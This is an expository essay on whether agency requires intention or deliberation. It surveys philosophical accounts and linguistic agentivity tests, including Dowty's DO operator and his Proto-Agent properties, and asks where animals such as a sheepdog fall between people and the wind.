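# Does Agency Require Intention? Dowty's Account of Agents and the Intermediate Case of Animals

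## What do "agent", "intentional" and "deliberate" mean?

In the most general philosophical sense, an agent is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Linguists use "agent" for the part that a participant plays in a sentence about an event. In both fields people disagree over whether an agent has to act on purpose, and this disagreement matters most for animals. Suppose a shepherd orders a dog to lie down, the dog does so, and a moment later the wind shuts a gate behind them. Did the shepherd, the dog and the wind all act, or only some of them?

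Everyone would agree that the shepherd acted, and hardly anyone would say the wind did, except as a figure of speech. The dog is harder to classify. It did what the shepherd told it to do, which sounds like acting, but it is less clear whether it meant to do anything or thought about it. The opening of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* gives a similar series. When a fire burns a log, the fire is active and the log is passive. Ants building a nest and a cat stalking a bird act in a sense in which the fire does not. Humans also do things intentionally, such as knitting a sweater or protesting an injustice, which philosophers in a tradition going back at least to Plato and Aristotle regard as practical expressions of reason. Someone who follows that tradition still has to decide whether the ants and the cat are agents of a simpler sort or not agents at all.

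### The agent of a sentence and the agent that can act

Linguists classify the participants in a sentence by the part each one plays in the event. In "The shepherd called the dog", the shepherd is the agent and the dog is the patient, the participant acted on. Here, a *role agent* is the participant that a sentence presents as doing what the verb describes. In "The wind shut the gate", the wind is the role agent, just as the shepherd is in "The shepherd shut the gate". But someone who says that the wind shut the gate isn't thereby crediting it with an ability to act. So something can be a role agent without being an agent in the capacity sense, which means a being or system that is able to act.

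Being able to act also doesn't guarantee the role of agent. In "The gate hit the dog", the dog is the patient, even though it can act. The role also depends on the wording. "The gate shut" has no role agent, even when it describes the same event as "The wind shut the gate". The meaning of a sentence determines which participant is the role agent, while the dog's ability to act is a fact about the dog, however the sentence describes it.

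Some linguists use "agent" only for participants who act willingly and give the wind another label, such as "force". This works well for sorting sentences, but it makes willingness part of the definition. The broader definition has the advantage of leaving open whether an agent must act willingly.

David Dowty, an American linguist and professor emeritus at Ohio State University, proposed in 1991 that linguists treat the agent as a cluster of properties, the Proto-Agent, rather than a single all-or-nothing role. A participant may have all, some or none of these properties. His theory of verb meaning is relevant to questions about agency in dogs because a verb's meaning determines what must be true of whoever or whatever does the thing it describes, and so provides evidence about what speakers count as doing something.

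Linguists call such a requirement a *lexical entailment*, meaning something that must be true of a participant whenever the verb truly applies. In an example of Dowty's that the linguist Elisabetta Ježek quotes, "x builds y" entails that x performs purposeful actions and that an artefact y comes into existence as a result. "Shut" does not entail purposeful action, so the wind can shut a gate but cannot build one. But people naturally say that ants build a nest. Either ants perform purposeful actions, or "build" entails less than Dowty supposed, or the speakers are using the word loosely.

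According to Levin (2019), in *On Dowty's 'Thematic Proto-roles and Argument Selection'*, Dowty held that his entailments follow real-world distinctions between kinds of events, and that these distinctions matter to human life. Even so, studying verbs can show only what a subject must be like for a sentence to be true, not whether a dog is like that.

Philosophers have a very broad sense of "agent" too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* explains that things can be said to act on each other whenever one brings about a change in another, which makes agency "virtually everywhere". In this sense the wind is an agent without qualification, the gate is its patient, and the dog is clearly an agent too. Philosophers more usually use "agency" in a much narrower sense, for the performance of intentional actions. The dispute is over where, between those extremes, the capacity to act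 begins.

### Aboutness, volition, intention and deliberation

The word "intentional" causes trouble of its own, because four different things go under it or close to it.

Philosophers use "intentionality" for the power of mental states to be about something or to stand for it, which has little to do with acting on purpose. Speaks (2007), in *Intentionality*, gives "aboutness" as the closest synonym. Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in the late nineteenth century. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred all have intentionality. Intentions have it too, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* warns against confusing the two words, since an intention is one particular state of mind, with a special part in bringing actions about. If a dog is afraid of a wolf behind a wall, its fear is about a wolf, even if no wolf is there, but the dog isn't afraid on purpose.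 Evidence that an animal has thoughts or feelings about things is therefore not by itself evidence that it acts intentionally. Having an intention does require intentionality, since anyone who intends to shut a gate has a state of mind about a gate.

Linguists use *volition* to mean a participant's willing involvement in an event. Two participants in the same event can differ in volition. Levin explains that for "Kim hugged Sandy" to be true, only Kim has to be willingly involved, whereas "Kim and Sandy hugged" requires both to be. Some languages mark volition in their grammar. In Tibetan, the verb in "I looked" can take an ending that marks the speaker's willing involvement, but the verb in "I saw" cannot.

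Volition and intention can differ, although many linguists treat them as the same thing, and for many sentences this causes no problems. A walker who strolls through an open gate into a private field is trespassing. She enters willingly, but she may not intend to trespass, because she doesn't know whose field it is. Dowty therefore listed two requirements for verbs such as "murder" and "nominate". The subject must do something willingly and must intend it to be an act of the kind the verb names.

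An *intentional action* is something that a person or animal does on purpose under at least one description of it. One event can be described in many ways. When the shepherd shouts, she orders the dog to lie down and also wakes a baby in the farmhouse. She gives the order on purpose, but she does not wake the baby on purpose and may not know that there is one. On the usual account, her reasons make the shout purposeful under the description "ordering the dog". *Illusions of Intentionality* (Carruthers, 2025) gives the common form of this account, that people do intentional actions for reasons and select them in the light of their beliefs and desires. The shepherd wants the dog to lie down and believes that shouting will get it to do so.

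A *deliberate action* also takes forethought. In *The Logic of Deliberate Action*, the logician Krister Segerberg (1982) divides it into two stages: deliberation, in which the agent decides what to do, and performance, in which the agent does it. The deliberation can be very slight. On his account, someone who wants to close the door, has no overriding reason not to, and gets up and closes it has acted deliberately. By that standard almost every intentional action is deliberate, so the distinction is of little use. It is more useful if "deliberation" means actually weighing whether to do something, or how.

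In that stricter sense, many intentional acts are not deliberate. An experienced driver who brakes when a traffic light turns red can explain that the light was red and she wanted to stop, but she did not weigh braking against driving on. Pollard (2002), in *Habits in Action*, describes habitual action in general as involving no deliberation but still being under the person's control, which means roughly that she can start, steer or stop what she is doing.

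Carruthers would not accept the driver as an example, because he places habitual, speeded and skilled acts outside intentional action. In his view, people explain such acts, even their own, by beliefs and desires so easily that they fall for an illusion. The driver's ready answer would be a story that her mind supplies, not the cause of her braking. A different example avoids this objection. The driver notices an old friend on the pavement and pulls over to say hello. She stops because she wants to talk to the friend, not out of habit, but she has not deliberated about it. The philosopher John McDowell (2011) makes the general point that one can act intentionally on the spur of the moment, without a prior intention to do so.

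Everyday English is less tidy. In *Three ways of spilling ink*, the philosopher J. L. Austin (1966) tried to distinguish "intentionally", "deliberately" and "on purpose", which most speakers use interchangeably. "Deliberate" can also mean just "unhurried", and it often covers harm that someone foresees and accepts. If the shepherd thinks it over and drives her flock across a neighbour's seedlings to get ahead of a storm, the neighbour will say that she trampled them deliberately, and she may reply that she never intended to harm them. For the argument about agency, it is enough to treat a deliberate action as an intentional action with forethought.

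None of this establishes why the dog lay down. It might have done so willingly, with no further goal. It might have had a goal, such as getting a biscuit, without weighing the pros and cons of lying down. Or it might have heard the command as being about itself, or about lying down, and still have dropped purely by reflex.

### Three claims about agency

What does a being need in order to be an agent in the capacity sense? There are three claims to compare:

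1. Agency requires deliberation.
2. Agency requires intention, but not deliberation.
3. Agency requires neither.

Aristotle is the classic source for the claim that action requires a capacity for deliberation. He granted that animals move voluntarily, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, but he reserved action proper (*praxis*) for mature human beings because he thought animals lack this capacity. Ralf Stoecker defends a modern version, in which an agent must be able to act on the basis of arguments, meaning grounds on which one might reasonably act.

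Donald Davidson, whose essays from the 1960s onwards shaped much of the present debate, held that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. This idea is the core of what philosophers now call the standard conception of action. The driver who pulls over on an impulse easily meets this requirement. Whether the dog meets it depends on whether dogs can intend anything, and people who accept the requirement have disagreed about that. Davidson thought that animals cannot act intentionally, while Elizabeth Anscombe, the other founder of the standard conception, thought that they can, though not in the way that creatures with language do.

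Philosophers have claimed on different grounds that agency requires neither. Helen Steward requires an agent to have some control over what it does, to be a subject, and to have attitudes towards objects around it, but not to act for reasons. Fred Dretske requires only that it represent the world, in responses it has learned from experience. Harry Frankfurt regarded the purposeful behaviour of animals as a low-level kind of active doing. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action illustrates this with a spider walking across a table, and contrasts it with a person who coughs, blinks or blushes, who is usually passive. Other philosophers reach the claim by considering human action. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, Carl Ginet, Timothy O'Connor and E. J. Lowe are among those who think agency consists in a power to initiate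 action, which a person may exercise spontaneously, for no reason and without prior intent.

Anyone who answers "neither" has said what an agent can do without, but still has to explain what an agent must have that a dog has and the wind lacks. Steward tries to explain this with control, and Dretske with learned representations.

To say that agency "requires" deliberation or intention is to say that an agent must be capable of it, not that it must do so every time it acts. For Aristotle, an agent must be able to deliberate, and a being with that ability is still an agent when it catches a falling cup without deliberating. The standard conception likewise allows unintentional actions if they derive from intentional ones, so the shepherd did wake the baby. People who sometimes act thoughtlessly therefore don't test these claims, since they can deliberate and form intentions at other times.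 A better test is a creature that never deliberates, or never intends anything, and still seems to do things.

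## How do linguists test for an agent, and what do orders and persuasion show?

Linguists use *agentivity tests* to decide whether a verb describes something its subject does. These tests are sentence frames that are supposed to accept only agents. The simplest is an order. "Draw a circle!" makes sense and "Know the answer!" does not, which suggests that drawing is something an agent does and knowing is not. But the frames require very different things of a subject, so one can be used to argue that agency takes deliberation and another to argue that it takes hardly anything.

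George Lakoff introduced several of the tests in *Stative Adjectives and Verbs in English* (1966) to separate words for states from words for activities. Adjectives as well as verbs can be divided this way. For example, it makes sense to tell someone to be careful, but not to be tall. In *Semantic Interpretation in Generative Grammar* (1972), Ray Jackendoff focused on agents themselves, characterising them by their will towards the action and using expressions of purpose to identify them. Later lists, such as the one in Gawron's *Aspect, Roles, and Lexical Semantics* (2007), combine both kinds of test, on the assumption that neither states nor momentary changes such as noticing can have agents.

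### What each frame requires

An imperative used as an order needs an addressee who can comply. "Walk in the park!" works as an order, but "Notice the spot on my jacket!" doesn't, because people can choose to look at a jacket but can't notice a spot at will. The addressee's control can be indirect. Parents tell children to go to sleep, and although nobody can fall asleep just by deciding to, a child can lie still and close its eyes. "Don't fall!" requires only that the addressee can take care. Some imperatives express wishes rather than orders, so "Get well soon!" is no evidence that recovering is an action.

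Sentences with "order" avoid that last difficulty, since the verb names the kind of speech act. "The captain ordered the crew to lower the sails" is fine, but "The captain ordered the crew to know the way" is odd. The first sentence does not entail that the crew did anything, since they may have refused. It presents them as able to obey. Obeying requires acting because of the order, but it doesn't require first weighing whether to do so. A sailor who lets go of a rope because his hands are numb, just as the captain shouts "Let go!", hasn't obeyed.

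"Persuade" is more demanding. Gawron accepts "Jubal persuaded Mary to walk in the park" but not "Jubal persuaded Mary to know the answer". To persuade Mary, Jubal has to give her something to consider, such as a reason, a plea or a promise, and she has to decide to go as a result. This frame comes closest to Stoecker's idea of an agent as someone who can act on the basis of arguments.

Yet the person Jubal persuades need not carry out the action. "Jubal persuaded Mary to undergo an operation" is acceptable, even though the surgeon operates. Mary only has to have a say in whether the operation happens. Her willingness comes from the meaning of "persuade", since people can undergo operations while unconscious and without having agreed. According to Dillon's *Some postulates characterizing volitive NPs*, one problem that gave Jackendoff and others difficulty was how a predicate can mark a participant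 in the clause below it as willing.

The verb "force" does not require willingness. "The robber forced the clerk to open the safe" is fine, but "The robber forced the clerk to know the combination" is odd. The clerk opens the safe against her wishes, though still on purpose, to avoid something worse. But "The frost forced the pipe to burst" is also acceptable, even though a pipe can neither comply nor refuse. With an inanimate object, "force" means physical pressure, so the test is useful only if one already knows that the participant can give in to a threat.

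The frame "What X did was..." requires much less of its subject, which doesn't have to understand or choose anything. Gawron accepts "What John did was draw a circle", rejects "What John did was know the answer", and places "What John did was notice the spot on my jacket" somewhere in between. Ježek quotes an example from the British linguist D. A. Cruse, "What the wind did was to blow the tree down", which is good English even though no one could order or persuade the wind to do it.

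Adverbs such as "deliberately" and "carefully" imply intention. Mary can carefully draw a circle, but she can't carefully know the answer. These adverbs do not require activity, since Mary can deliberately stay in bed or say nothing. They also show only that a verb is compatible with intention, not that it requires it. Mary can deliberately walk into a room, but people also walk into the wrong room by mistake.

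Linguists use purpose clauses to pick out subjects with a goal. Gawron contrasts "John took the book from Bill in order to read it" with the doubtful "John received the book from Bill in order to read it". Both sentences could describe the same handover, and John may want to read the book in either case, but taking the book is up to John, while receiving it depends on Bill. The purpose doesn't have to be the subject's own, though. "The door has a spring in order to close by itself" states the designer's purpose, and "The heart beats faster in order to supply the muscles" states a biological function that nobody needs to have had in mind.

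### "Build", "roll", "fall" and "know"

If all the frames tested for the same property, they would sort verbs the same way. The table shows how three of the frames sort four verbs. The judgements reflect ordinary English usage, and speakers may disagree about the doubtful one.

| Sentence | As an order | After "persuade" | After "What X did was" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary builds a wall | good | good | good |
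| Mary rolls down the hill | good | good | good |
| The ball rolls down the hill | bad | bad | good |
| Mary falls off the ladder | good only if she lets herself fall | good only if she lets herself fall | doubtful |
| Mary knows the answer | bad | bad | bad |

Whether "roll" passes the tests for an agent depends on its subject and on the test frame. A rolling ball fits the frame "What X did was roll", but a ball can't take an order. The tests therefore don't detect a single property that some verbs have and others lack, although "build" and "know" make it look as if they do.

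"Fall" raises a different problem, because an order can give a verb a special meaning. A film director can shout "Fall!" to a stuntman, and the order makes sense because "fall" here means letting oneself drop, which most people who fall don't do. Even "know" can change in this way. It is reasonable to tell an actor "Know your lines by Friday!" because it means that he should learn them. So a verb that passes the test may describe something that people can do on purpose, or it may only have a related meaning that does.

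Grimm (2005), in *The Lattice of Case and Agentivity*, separates what a verb requires from what a whole sentence suggests. "Oscar smiled at Jane" suggests that Oscar smiled willingly, but the verb "smile" doesn't require willingness, even though it is easily used in an order. "Oscar smiled at Jane although he had planned all morning to ignore her" is not a contradiction, and most readers will take this smile to be involuntary. Very few English verbs require willingness, according to work that Grimm cites.

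### Cruse's four features

Linguists of the period disagreed even about common verbs. Cruse (1973), in *Some thoughts on agentivity*, pointed out that John Lyons treated the subject of "see" as agentive, while Charles Fillmore gave it another role and Jeffrey Gruber classed the verb as non-agentive. Lyons and another linguist, Michael Halliday, also disagreed about the status of the prisoners in "John marched the prisoners", who do the marching but do it on John's orders. Cruse's solution was to divide agentivity into several features. *Agentivity Decomposition*, a formal restatement of his paper, lists four of them with his examples:

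- *Volitive*: the sentence states or implies an act of will, as in "John deliberately drifted downstream".
- *Effective*: something exerts force because of its position, motion or energy, as in "The bullet smashed the collar-bone".
- *Initiative*: someone starts an action by giving a command, as in "The warder marched the prisoners".
- *Agentive*: something uses its own body's internal energy, as in "John ran".

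The name of the last feature is confusing, since Cruse also used "agentivity" for the whole subject. Here "own energy" is clearer.

The features can occur separately. John needs no energy of his own to drift, since the river carries him, but he has decided to let it. The bullet has force but no will. The warder gives the command, and the prisoners supply the energy. Running takes energy but doesn't have to involve a command to anyone else or, on this account, an act of will.

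A sentence passes the "What X did" test if its subject has at least one of the four features, which is why the test is so easy to pass. "John is standing by the door" can count as a report of something John is doing, even though nothing about him is changing. His will is involved, because he can stop standing there if he wants to. It is doubtful whether Mary's fall from the ladder is something she did, because she doesn't will it, gravity supplies the energy, and she exerts force on something else only if she hits it.

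An order makes sense only if its addressee can do more than use its own energy. The prisoners must also understand the warder, or at least respond to his command as a command. A clockwork mouse runs on energy stored in its own body, but it will not stop because someone tells it to. Cruse's features therefore explain well why the wind passes one test and fails another, but not what it takes to understand a command or to have a will. They also leave open whether something that moves by its own energy, such as a dog, must be moving willingly.

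### Dowty's operator DO

In *Word Meaning and Montague Grammar* (1979), twelve years before he proposed the Proto-Agent, Dowty tried to represent the difference between doing something and being in a state within the meanings of verbs. He started from four classes that the philosopher Zeno Vendler had distinguished: states, activities, achievements and accomplishments. Dowty analysed them with three operators, DO, CAUSE and BECOME, which stand for elements of meaning rather than for English words. With the general formulas that Bohnemeyer (2001) sets out in *Argument and Event Structure in Yukatek Verb Classes*, simple examples look like this:

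- State: know(Mary, the answer)
- Activity: DO(Mary, walk(Mary))
- Achievement: BECOME(open(the gate))
- Accomplishment: [DO(Mary, push(Mary, the gate))] CAUSE [BECOME(open(the gate))]

The last formula means that Mary's pushing the gate causes it to become open. "Build" has the same structure, with the existence of a wall or a house as the result. Ross (1972), in *Act*, proposed placing an abstract "do" above verbs of action. If this is right, it explains the tests. As Gawron notes, states and achievements fail the tests because their formulas contain no DO.

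BECOME has a fairly clear truth condition. Roughly, "BECOME(open(the gate))" is true of a stretch of time if the gate is not open at the start and is open at the end. DO is harder to define because comparing the start and end will not reveal it. A child who rolls down a hill for fun and one who rolls down after tripping may follow the same path at the same speed.

Dowty's DO adds control. On Bohnemeyer's account, activity verbs differ from state verbs because they entail the "unmediated control" of an agent. So DO(x, φ), where φ is what x does, is true if φ is true and is under x's unmediated control. "Unmediated" excludes cases in which someone brings something about through another person's action. The warder controls the prisoners' marching only through the prisoners, and he has unmediated control only over his shouting.

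Control in this sense is different from intention. A man who hums while he works may not intend to hum, or even know that he is humming, yet he can stop as soon as a colleague complains. A gambler who throws a six may have intended to, but she controls only the throw, not how the die lands. Some linguists do include will in control. Grimm, for example, defines a controller as a participant that starts the event, is conscious of it and wills it. By that definition, the man who hums without noticing does not control his humming. Dowty's phrase doesn't commit him to such a strong definition, and it better fits the ordinary idea of control as being able to start, steer or stop what one is doing.

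Dowty himself was not satisfied with DO, and Osswald's *Activities, Accomplishments and Causation* traces his doubts through Dowty's book. On page 118, Dowty compared DO with implicative verbs such as "manage". "Mary managed to open the gate" is true if and only if she opened it, and "managed" adds only the suggestion that this was difficult. Dowty concluded that DO's contribution "is entirely in its conventional implicature", meaning that what DO conveys by convention doesn't affect whether the sentence is true.

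This is hard to reconcile with the claim that activity verbs entail control. Suppose a sleepwalker crosses the landing. If "walk" entails control, then either she didn't walk or she was in control after all. If control is only an implicature, then she did walk, and saying so is at worst misleading. The second answer is more plausible, since nobody thinks that "sleepwalker" is a contradiction. So the truth of "Mary walked" doesn't establish that Mary was in control, let alone that she intended to walk.

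On the next page Dowty called it "doubtful that DO can really distinguish all activities from statives", and on page 121, according to Osswald, he seriously questioned whether it could mark intention or control. Later in the book he proposed a different classification, reproduced by Oehl in *Predicate Classes*, which classifies verbs as agentive or non-agentive independently of their timing. "Know" is a non-agentive state, but being polite can be an agentive one, which fits the fact that people can tell each other to be polite. "Sit" can be either, because a person sits in a chair and a vase sits on a shelf. "Make noise" and "rain" are non-agentive activities, and "walk" and "laugh" are agentive ones. Dowty described this classification as "fuzzy".

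"Roll" shows why he needed something like this. Bohnemeyer lists it with "bounce", "slide" and "spin" as a verb that describes an activity when judged by its timing, since rolling has no built-in end. But a ball has no control over its rolling, so DO(ball, roll(ball)) would be false. "Fall" also has no built-in end, and it describes a change of place that need not be under anyone's control.

The grammar of Yukatek Maya, a language of Mexico, Belize and Guatemala, divides these verbs in a way that control can't explain. The Yukatek verb for "roll" takes the same set of endings as the verbs for "walk" and "sing", even when the thing rolling is a ball. The verb for "fall" takes the same endings as the verb for "die", and so does one of the verbs for "eat", although eaters usually control their eating. Bohnemeyer concludes that these endings depend on whether the verb describes a change of state.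 A language can therefore have a grammatical class that looks like a class of actions but doesn't require the subject to have control.

### How Role and Reference Grammar changed the operator

Role and Reference Grammar, a theory of how verb meanings determine sentence structure, adopted much of Dowty's system. William Foley and Robert Van Valin's original 1984 version used DO for activities with an agent and a simple formula without DO for uncontrolled events such as falling. It also had a general activity predicate, *do′*, which did not specify whether there was an agent. In the 1990s the theory made *do′* the normal mark of an activity and restricted DO to verbs that require an agent.

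The reason becomes clear from "kill" and "murder". Van Valin and LaPolla (1997), in *Syntax*, propose a test for whether agency belongs to a verb's own meaning: add "unintentionally" and see whether the result is a contradiction. "John unintentionally killed his neighbor's dog" makes sense. "John unintentionally murdered his neighbor" does not. They therefore give both verbs the part of the formula that means "did something that caused the victim to become dead", but only "murder" has DO in front of it:

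- kill: [do′(x, ∅)] CAUSE [BECOME dead′(y)]
- murder: DO(x, [do′(x, ∅)] CAUSE [BECOME dead′(y)])

The symbol ∅ means that the verb does not specify what x did. Dowty's later classification instead lists "kill" as an agentive verb. Van Valin and LaPolla's treatment seems better, because otherwise English would need two verbs "kill", one for deliberate killings and one for accidental ones.

In the new system, the subject of *do′* is an *effector*, a participant that brings something about, whether or not it wants to or started the process. An agent is an effector with something added. Effectors are a very large class, because Van Valin and LaPolla use *do′* not only for walking and singing but also for spinning, shining and gurgling. A rolling ball is therefore no longer a problem. "Know" still has no *do′*. "Look at" has it but "see" does not, which settles part of the old disagreement over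 "see" and fits the fact that "Look at the comet!" is a more natural command than "See the comet!"

Because *do′* is so broad, it has very little meaning left. Osswald argues that it seems to add nothing to "walk", since do′(x, [walk′(x)]) means no more than walk′(x). It adds meaning only when the verb leaves the action unspecified, as "kill" does. Otherwise it mainly serves to identify which participant should be the subject.

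DO, on the other hand, has become stronger. Dowty's version was supposed to express control, but a test that uses "unintentionally" detects intention. The man who hums without noticing has control, since he could stop, but he hums unintentionally. Role and Reference Grammar therefore gave the name DO to a narrower property that is easier to test, and didn't settle whether Dowty's operator captured control.

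Languages differ in how many verbs have that property. English has few, while many Japanese verbs require an agent where their English counterparts do not. According to research that Van Valin and LaPolla cite, the ordinary Japanese verb for "kill" is odd with "the war" as its subject, and the ordinary verb for "break" is odd with "unintentionally". To say that Joan broke her glasses unintentionally, a Japanese speaker adds another verb. In English, "I fell down" can describe a deliberate or an accidental fall, but in Tsova-Tush, a language of the Caucasus, the first-person verb can take one ending for falling on purpose and another for falling by accident.

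English speakers usually infer agency from what they know about the subject. Dee Ann Holisky, who studied Tsova-Tush, argued that people tend to interpret a human effector as an agent unless something in the sentence indicates otherwise. This explains why "John killed the dog" sounds like an accusation, even though "kill" can also describe an accident. The verb doesn't indicate intention in "The dog killed the rabbit" either, so the hearer has to rely on what she already believes about dogs.

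## Where does Dowty place animals between agents and non-agents?

In the 1991 article that introduced the Proto-Agent, Dowty suggested that sentience is a matter of degree, and, as Levin reports, he pointed to computers and intelligent animals. Sentience is only one of the five properties in his list, so whether a dog falls halfway between a person and the wind also depends on the other four and on how he combined them.

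The frames with "order" and "persuade" suggest their own middle place for animals. They rule out the wind, but a shepherd can order her dog into the car and, if it won't go, persuade it with a biscuit, though "coax" would be the better word. This middle place is an inference from the tests, and Dowty's remark about sentience is no reason to attribute it to him. His earlier work was mainly about how verbs refer to time. Hinrichs and Nerbonne (2008) describe his 1972 dissertation as a study of the temporal semantics of verbs and his 1979 book as the high point of this research.

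### The Proto-Agent list and the choice of subject

In 1991 Dowty wanted to explain a fact about grammar. In "The shepherd built a wall", the builder is the subject and the wall is the object, and English has no verb that reverses them. Older theories gave every participant one role from a fixed list, such as agent, patient or instrument, but linguists never found a list that fitted every verb. Dowty instead picked out the lexical entailments that help to determine the subject and the object. There are five on the agent's side:

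- *Volition*: the participant is willingly involved in the event or state.
- *Sentience*: it is aware of the event or of another participant, or perceives it.
- *Causation*: it causes an event, or a change of state in another participant.
- *Movement*: it moves relative to another participant, as the runner does in "The runner crossed the finish line".
- *Independent existence*: it exists whether or not the event takes place. Dowty put this one in brackets because he had doubts about its relevance.

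A participant meets the sentience condition only if the verb requires it to notice something, so being a sentient creature is not enough. In "The shepherd weighs sixty kilos", the shepherd is sentient, but "weigh" doesn't require her to notice anything, and a sack of flour can weigh as much. Levin suggests that the linguist Stephen Wechsler's phrase "having a notion of" captures what Dowty meant.

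The Proto-Patient is a similar cluster of properties for patients. A typical patient changes state, is affected by another participant, stays still relative to that participant, and does not exist independently of the event. It may also be what Dowty called an *incremental theme*, meaning that one can measure the event's progress by it. For example, when half the wall is standing, the shepherd is halfway through building it.

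Dowty's Argument Selection Principle connects the two clusters to grammar by counting. Let A(x) be the number of Proto-Agent properties that the verb entails for participant x, and P(x) the number of Proto-Patient properties. Then, for a verb with a subject and an object:

- the participant with the highest A is the subject;
- the participant with the highest P is the direct object.

"Build" is the clearest possible case because the builder has all five agent properties and no patient properties, while the wall has all five patient properties and no agent properties. If two participants have roughly equal counts of these properties, either can be the subject. Dowty used this to explain why English can describe the same situation with both "The shepherd fears the wolf" and "The wolf frightens the shepherd."

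Many subjects are much less typical agents than a builder. The table shows which properties three verbs require of their subjects.

| Property | "assassinate" | "see" | "enter" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | yes | no | no |
| Sentience | yes | yes | no |
| Causation | yes | no | no |
| Movement | yes | no | yes |
| Independent existence | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The subject of "assassinate" has every property in Dowty's agent cluster, and everyone agrees that an assassin is an agent. Someone who sees a comet must perceive it, but she needn't have wanted to and does nothing to the comet, so many linguists call her an experiencer instead of an agent. "Enter" requires its subject only to exist and move, so a bullet can enter a wall. "See" and "enter" require the same number of properties, although only "see" requires a mind. The number of properties therefore shows how closely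 a subject fits the cluster, but not what sort of thing the subject is.

In some cases, English grammar does not seem to reflect this distinction. "Kim and Sandy collided" requires both of them to be moving, while "Kim collided with Sandy" requires only Kim to be. The extra property Kim must have is volition with "hug" and motion with "collide", and either is enough to make Kim the sole subject.

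Levin collects several objections to the theory. The properties overlap: anything volitional must be sentient, and a participant that wills, perceives, causes or moves must already exist, so a willing subject scores three points for what is partly the same fact. The principle also presupposes that a verb takes a subject and an object, so it can't explain why people see a comet but look *at* it.

Counting agent properties may be the wrong method. Dowty granted that causation might carry more weight than the other properties. Anthony Davis and Jean-Pierre Koenig argued that a participant that causes something is always the subject. If the verb involves no causing, sentience and volition determine the subject, and if they are absent, movement does. On this account, the number of properties doesn't matter for choosing a subject. This is a technical correction to the treatment of verbs, but it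 is also a serious reason for caution about ranking people, dogs and winds by adding up their properties.

### A person, a sheepdog and the wind

"The shepherd drove the sheep into the pen", "The dog drove the sheep into the pen" and "The wind drove the sheep into the pen" are all good English. If the verb has the same meaning in each sentence, it entails the same things about the shepherd, the dog and the wind, so they get the same score by Dowty's method. Hearers know that the three differ, but they don't learn this from the verb.

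Some linguists who adopted Dowty's list also let the nature of the participant count. According to *Shifting from animacy to agentivity* (2018), agent properties may come either from the verb or from what the participant is in itself. Dowty scored only what the verb requires. Giving scores to the shepherd, the dog and the wind themselves is therefore an extension of his theory. For the event of driving the sheep, with the shepherd walking behind the flock, it would look like this:

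| Property | Shepherd | Sheepdog | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volition | yes | disputed | no |
| Sentience | yes | yes, perhaps to a lesser degree | no |
| Causation | yes | yes | yes |
| Movement | yes | yes | yes |
| Independent existence | yes | yes | yes |
| Total | 5 | 4 or 5 | 3 |

The dog scores between the other two or level with the shepherd, depending on one cell, which records whether it acts willingly. The table doesn't help us fill in that cell. The totals are also a limited guide to the capacity to act. The wind gets three points out of five, more than someone who sees a comet, because Dowty chose the properties to explain which participant becomes the subject. Causation is very important for that purpose but matters much less for the capacity to act, since a falling rock can cause a great deal.

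A different list would give different totals. The version in *Shifting from animacy to agentivity* replaces relative movement with self-propelled movement, which a dog has and a bullet lacks. The paper also says that most of the agent properties imply, or at least strongly favour, a living participant. The dog would be closer to the shepherd on that version, even though the facts about dogs are the same.

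Another way to extend Dowty's theory, and one closer to his method, is to ask which verbs can be true of the dog instead of scoring it. "Drive", as in driving sheep, can take the wind, the dog or the shepherd as its subject. "Steal" requires a living subject, so it can take the dog or the shepherd but not the wind. *Argument Structure and Animacy Entailment* treats this requirement as an addition to the role that the structure of the sentence produces. "Murder" can take only the shepherd, except as a joke. This places animals between the wind and people. However, it reflects how people use the verbs, and they could be wrong about dogs.

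Animals also appear in sentences where someone else controls their movement, as when a rider gallops a horse through the woods or a lion-tamer jumps a lion through a hoop. Kudrnáčová (2013), in *Semantic roles of causer and causee*, applied Dowty's list to sentences like these. She found that the one that moves has three agent properties (volition, sentience and movement) but is under the control of the person who causes the movement. She calls this "reduced agentivity". As evidence, she notes that "John made Mary walk all by herself" is acceptable but "John walked Mary all by herself" is not.

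This reduction comes from the role a being plays, not from the being itself. Mary is just as able to act when John walks her to the door as when she goes alone, so the fact that riders gallop horses doesn't show that horses are lesser agents than their riders. If anything, Kudrnáčová's analysis supports counting the lion as an agent, because she holds that whoever makes the movement is willingly involved, and she includes the lion among her examples. But she doesn't argue separately that lions have a will.

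The wind can't take the rider's place. "The wind galloped the horse to the stable" is unacceptable because, according to Kudrnáčová, the subject must be able to form an intention for the movement beforehand. Yet she also discusses the linguist David Pesetsky's example "The wind ran Jane home", in which the wind does seem to take that place. Her explanation works better for "gallop" than for "run", which can describe many kinds of movement, including a car running into a wall.

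### Three readings of "intermediate"

Calling a sheepdog an intermediate case could mean that it has fewer of an agent's properties than a person does, that it has some such property to a lesser degree, or only that nobody is sure whether it has that property.

Under Dowty's theory, something can have fewer agent properties than a full agent, but only as a participant in a sentence. Levin describes participants with only some of the agent properties as having degrees of membership in the role, and such participants are common. In *Semantic Proto-Roles*, Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues (2015) carried out the first large-scale test of the theory on real text, with participants labelled property by property. According to Levin's summary, a few combinations of properties occurred often, but the vast majority occurred only a few times. There are therefore many positions between a full agent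 and a participant with no agent properties. A person who sees something she would rather not have seen is in one of them, and there is no reason to think that animals have one of their own.

The remark about computers and intelligent animals is different because it is about degrees of one property, sentience. Suppose sentience means having a notion of the event or of another participant in it. A shepherd and her dog are both aware of a stray sheep, but the shepherd may also be aware that it belongs to a neighbour and that she will have to telephone him. The dog has a much poorer notion of what is going on, and a computer that registers a visitor's password has, at best, a poorer notion still. Since sentience in this list means awareness or perception, the remark doesn't commit Dowty to the claim that computers feel anything, including pain.

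Dowty brought up computers and intelligent animals in response to critics who had complained that roles such as agent had no clear boundaries. He replied that, since his entailments reflect distinctions in the real world, there is "no reason to believe that all such classes must have discrete boundaries". People hesitate over whether computers and intelligent animals are sentient even when they know what sentience means. Dowty was therefore defending a theory that has to allow borderline cases, rather than proposing a theory of animals.

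The degree of sentience also doesn't affect the choice of subject. In "The dog saw the sheep", the dog is the subject, just as the shepherd would be. The Argument Selection Principle counts whole properties, so it makes no allowance for partial sentience.

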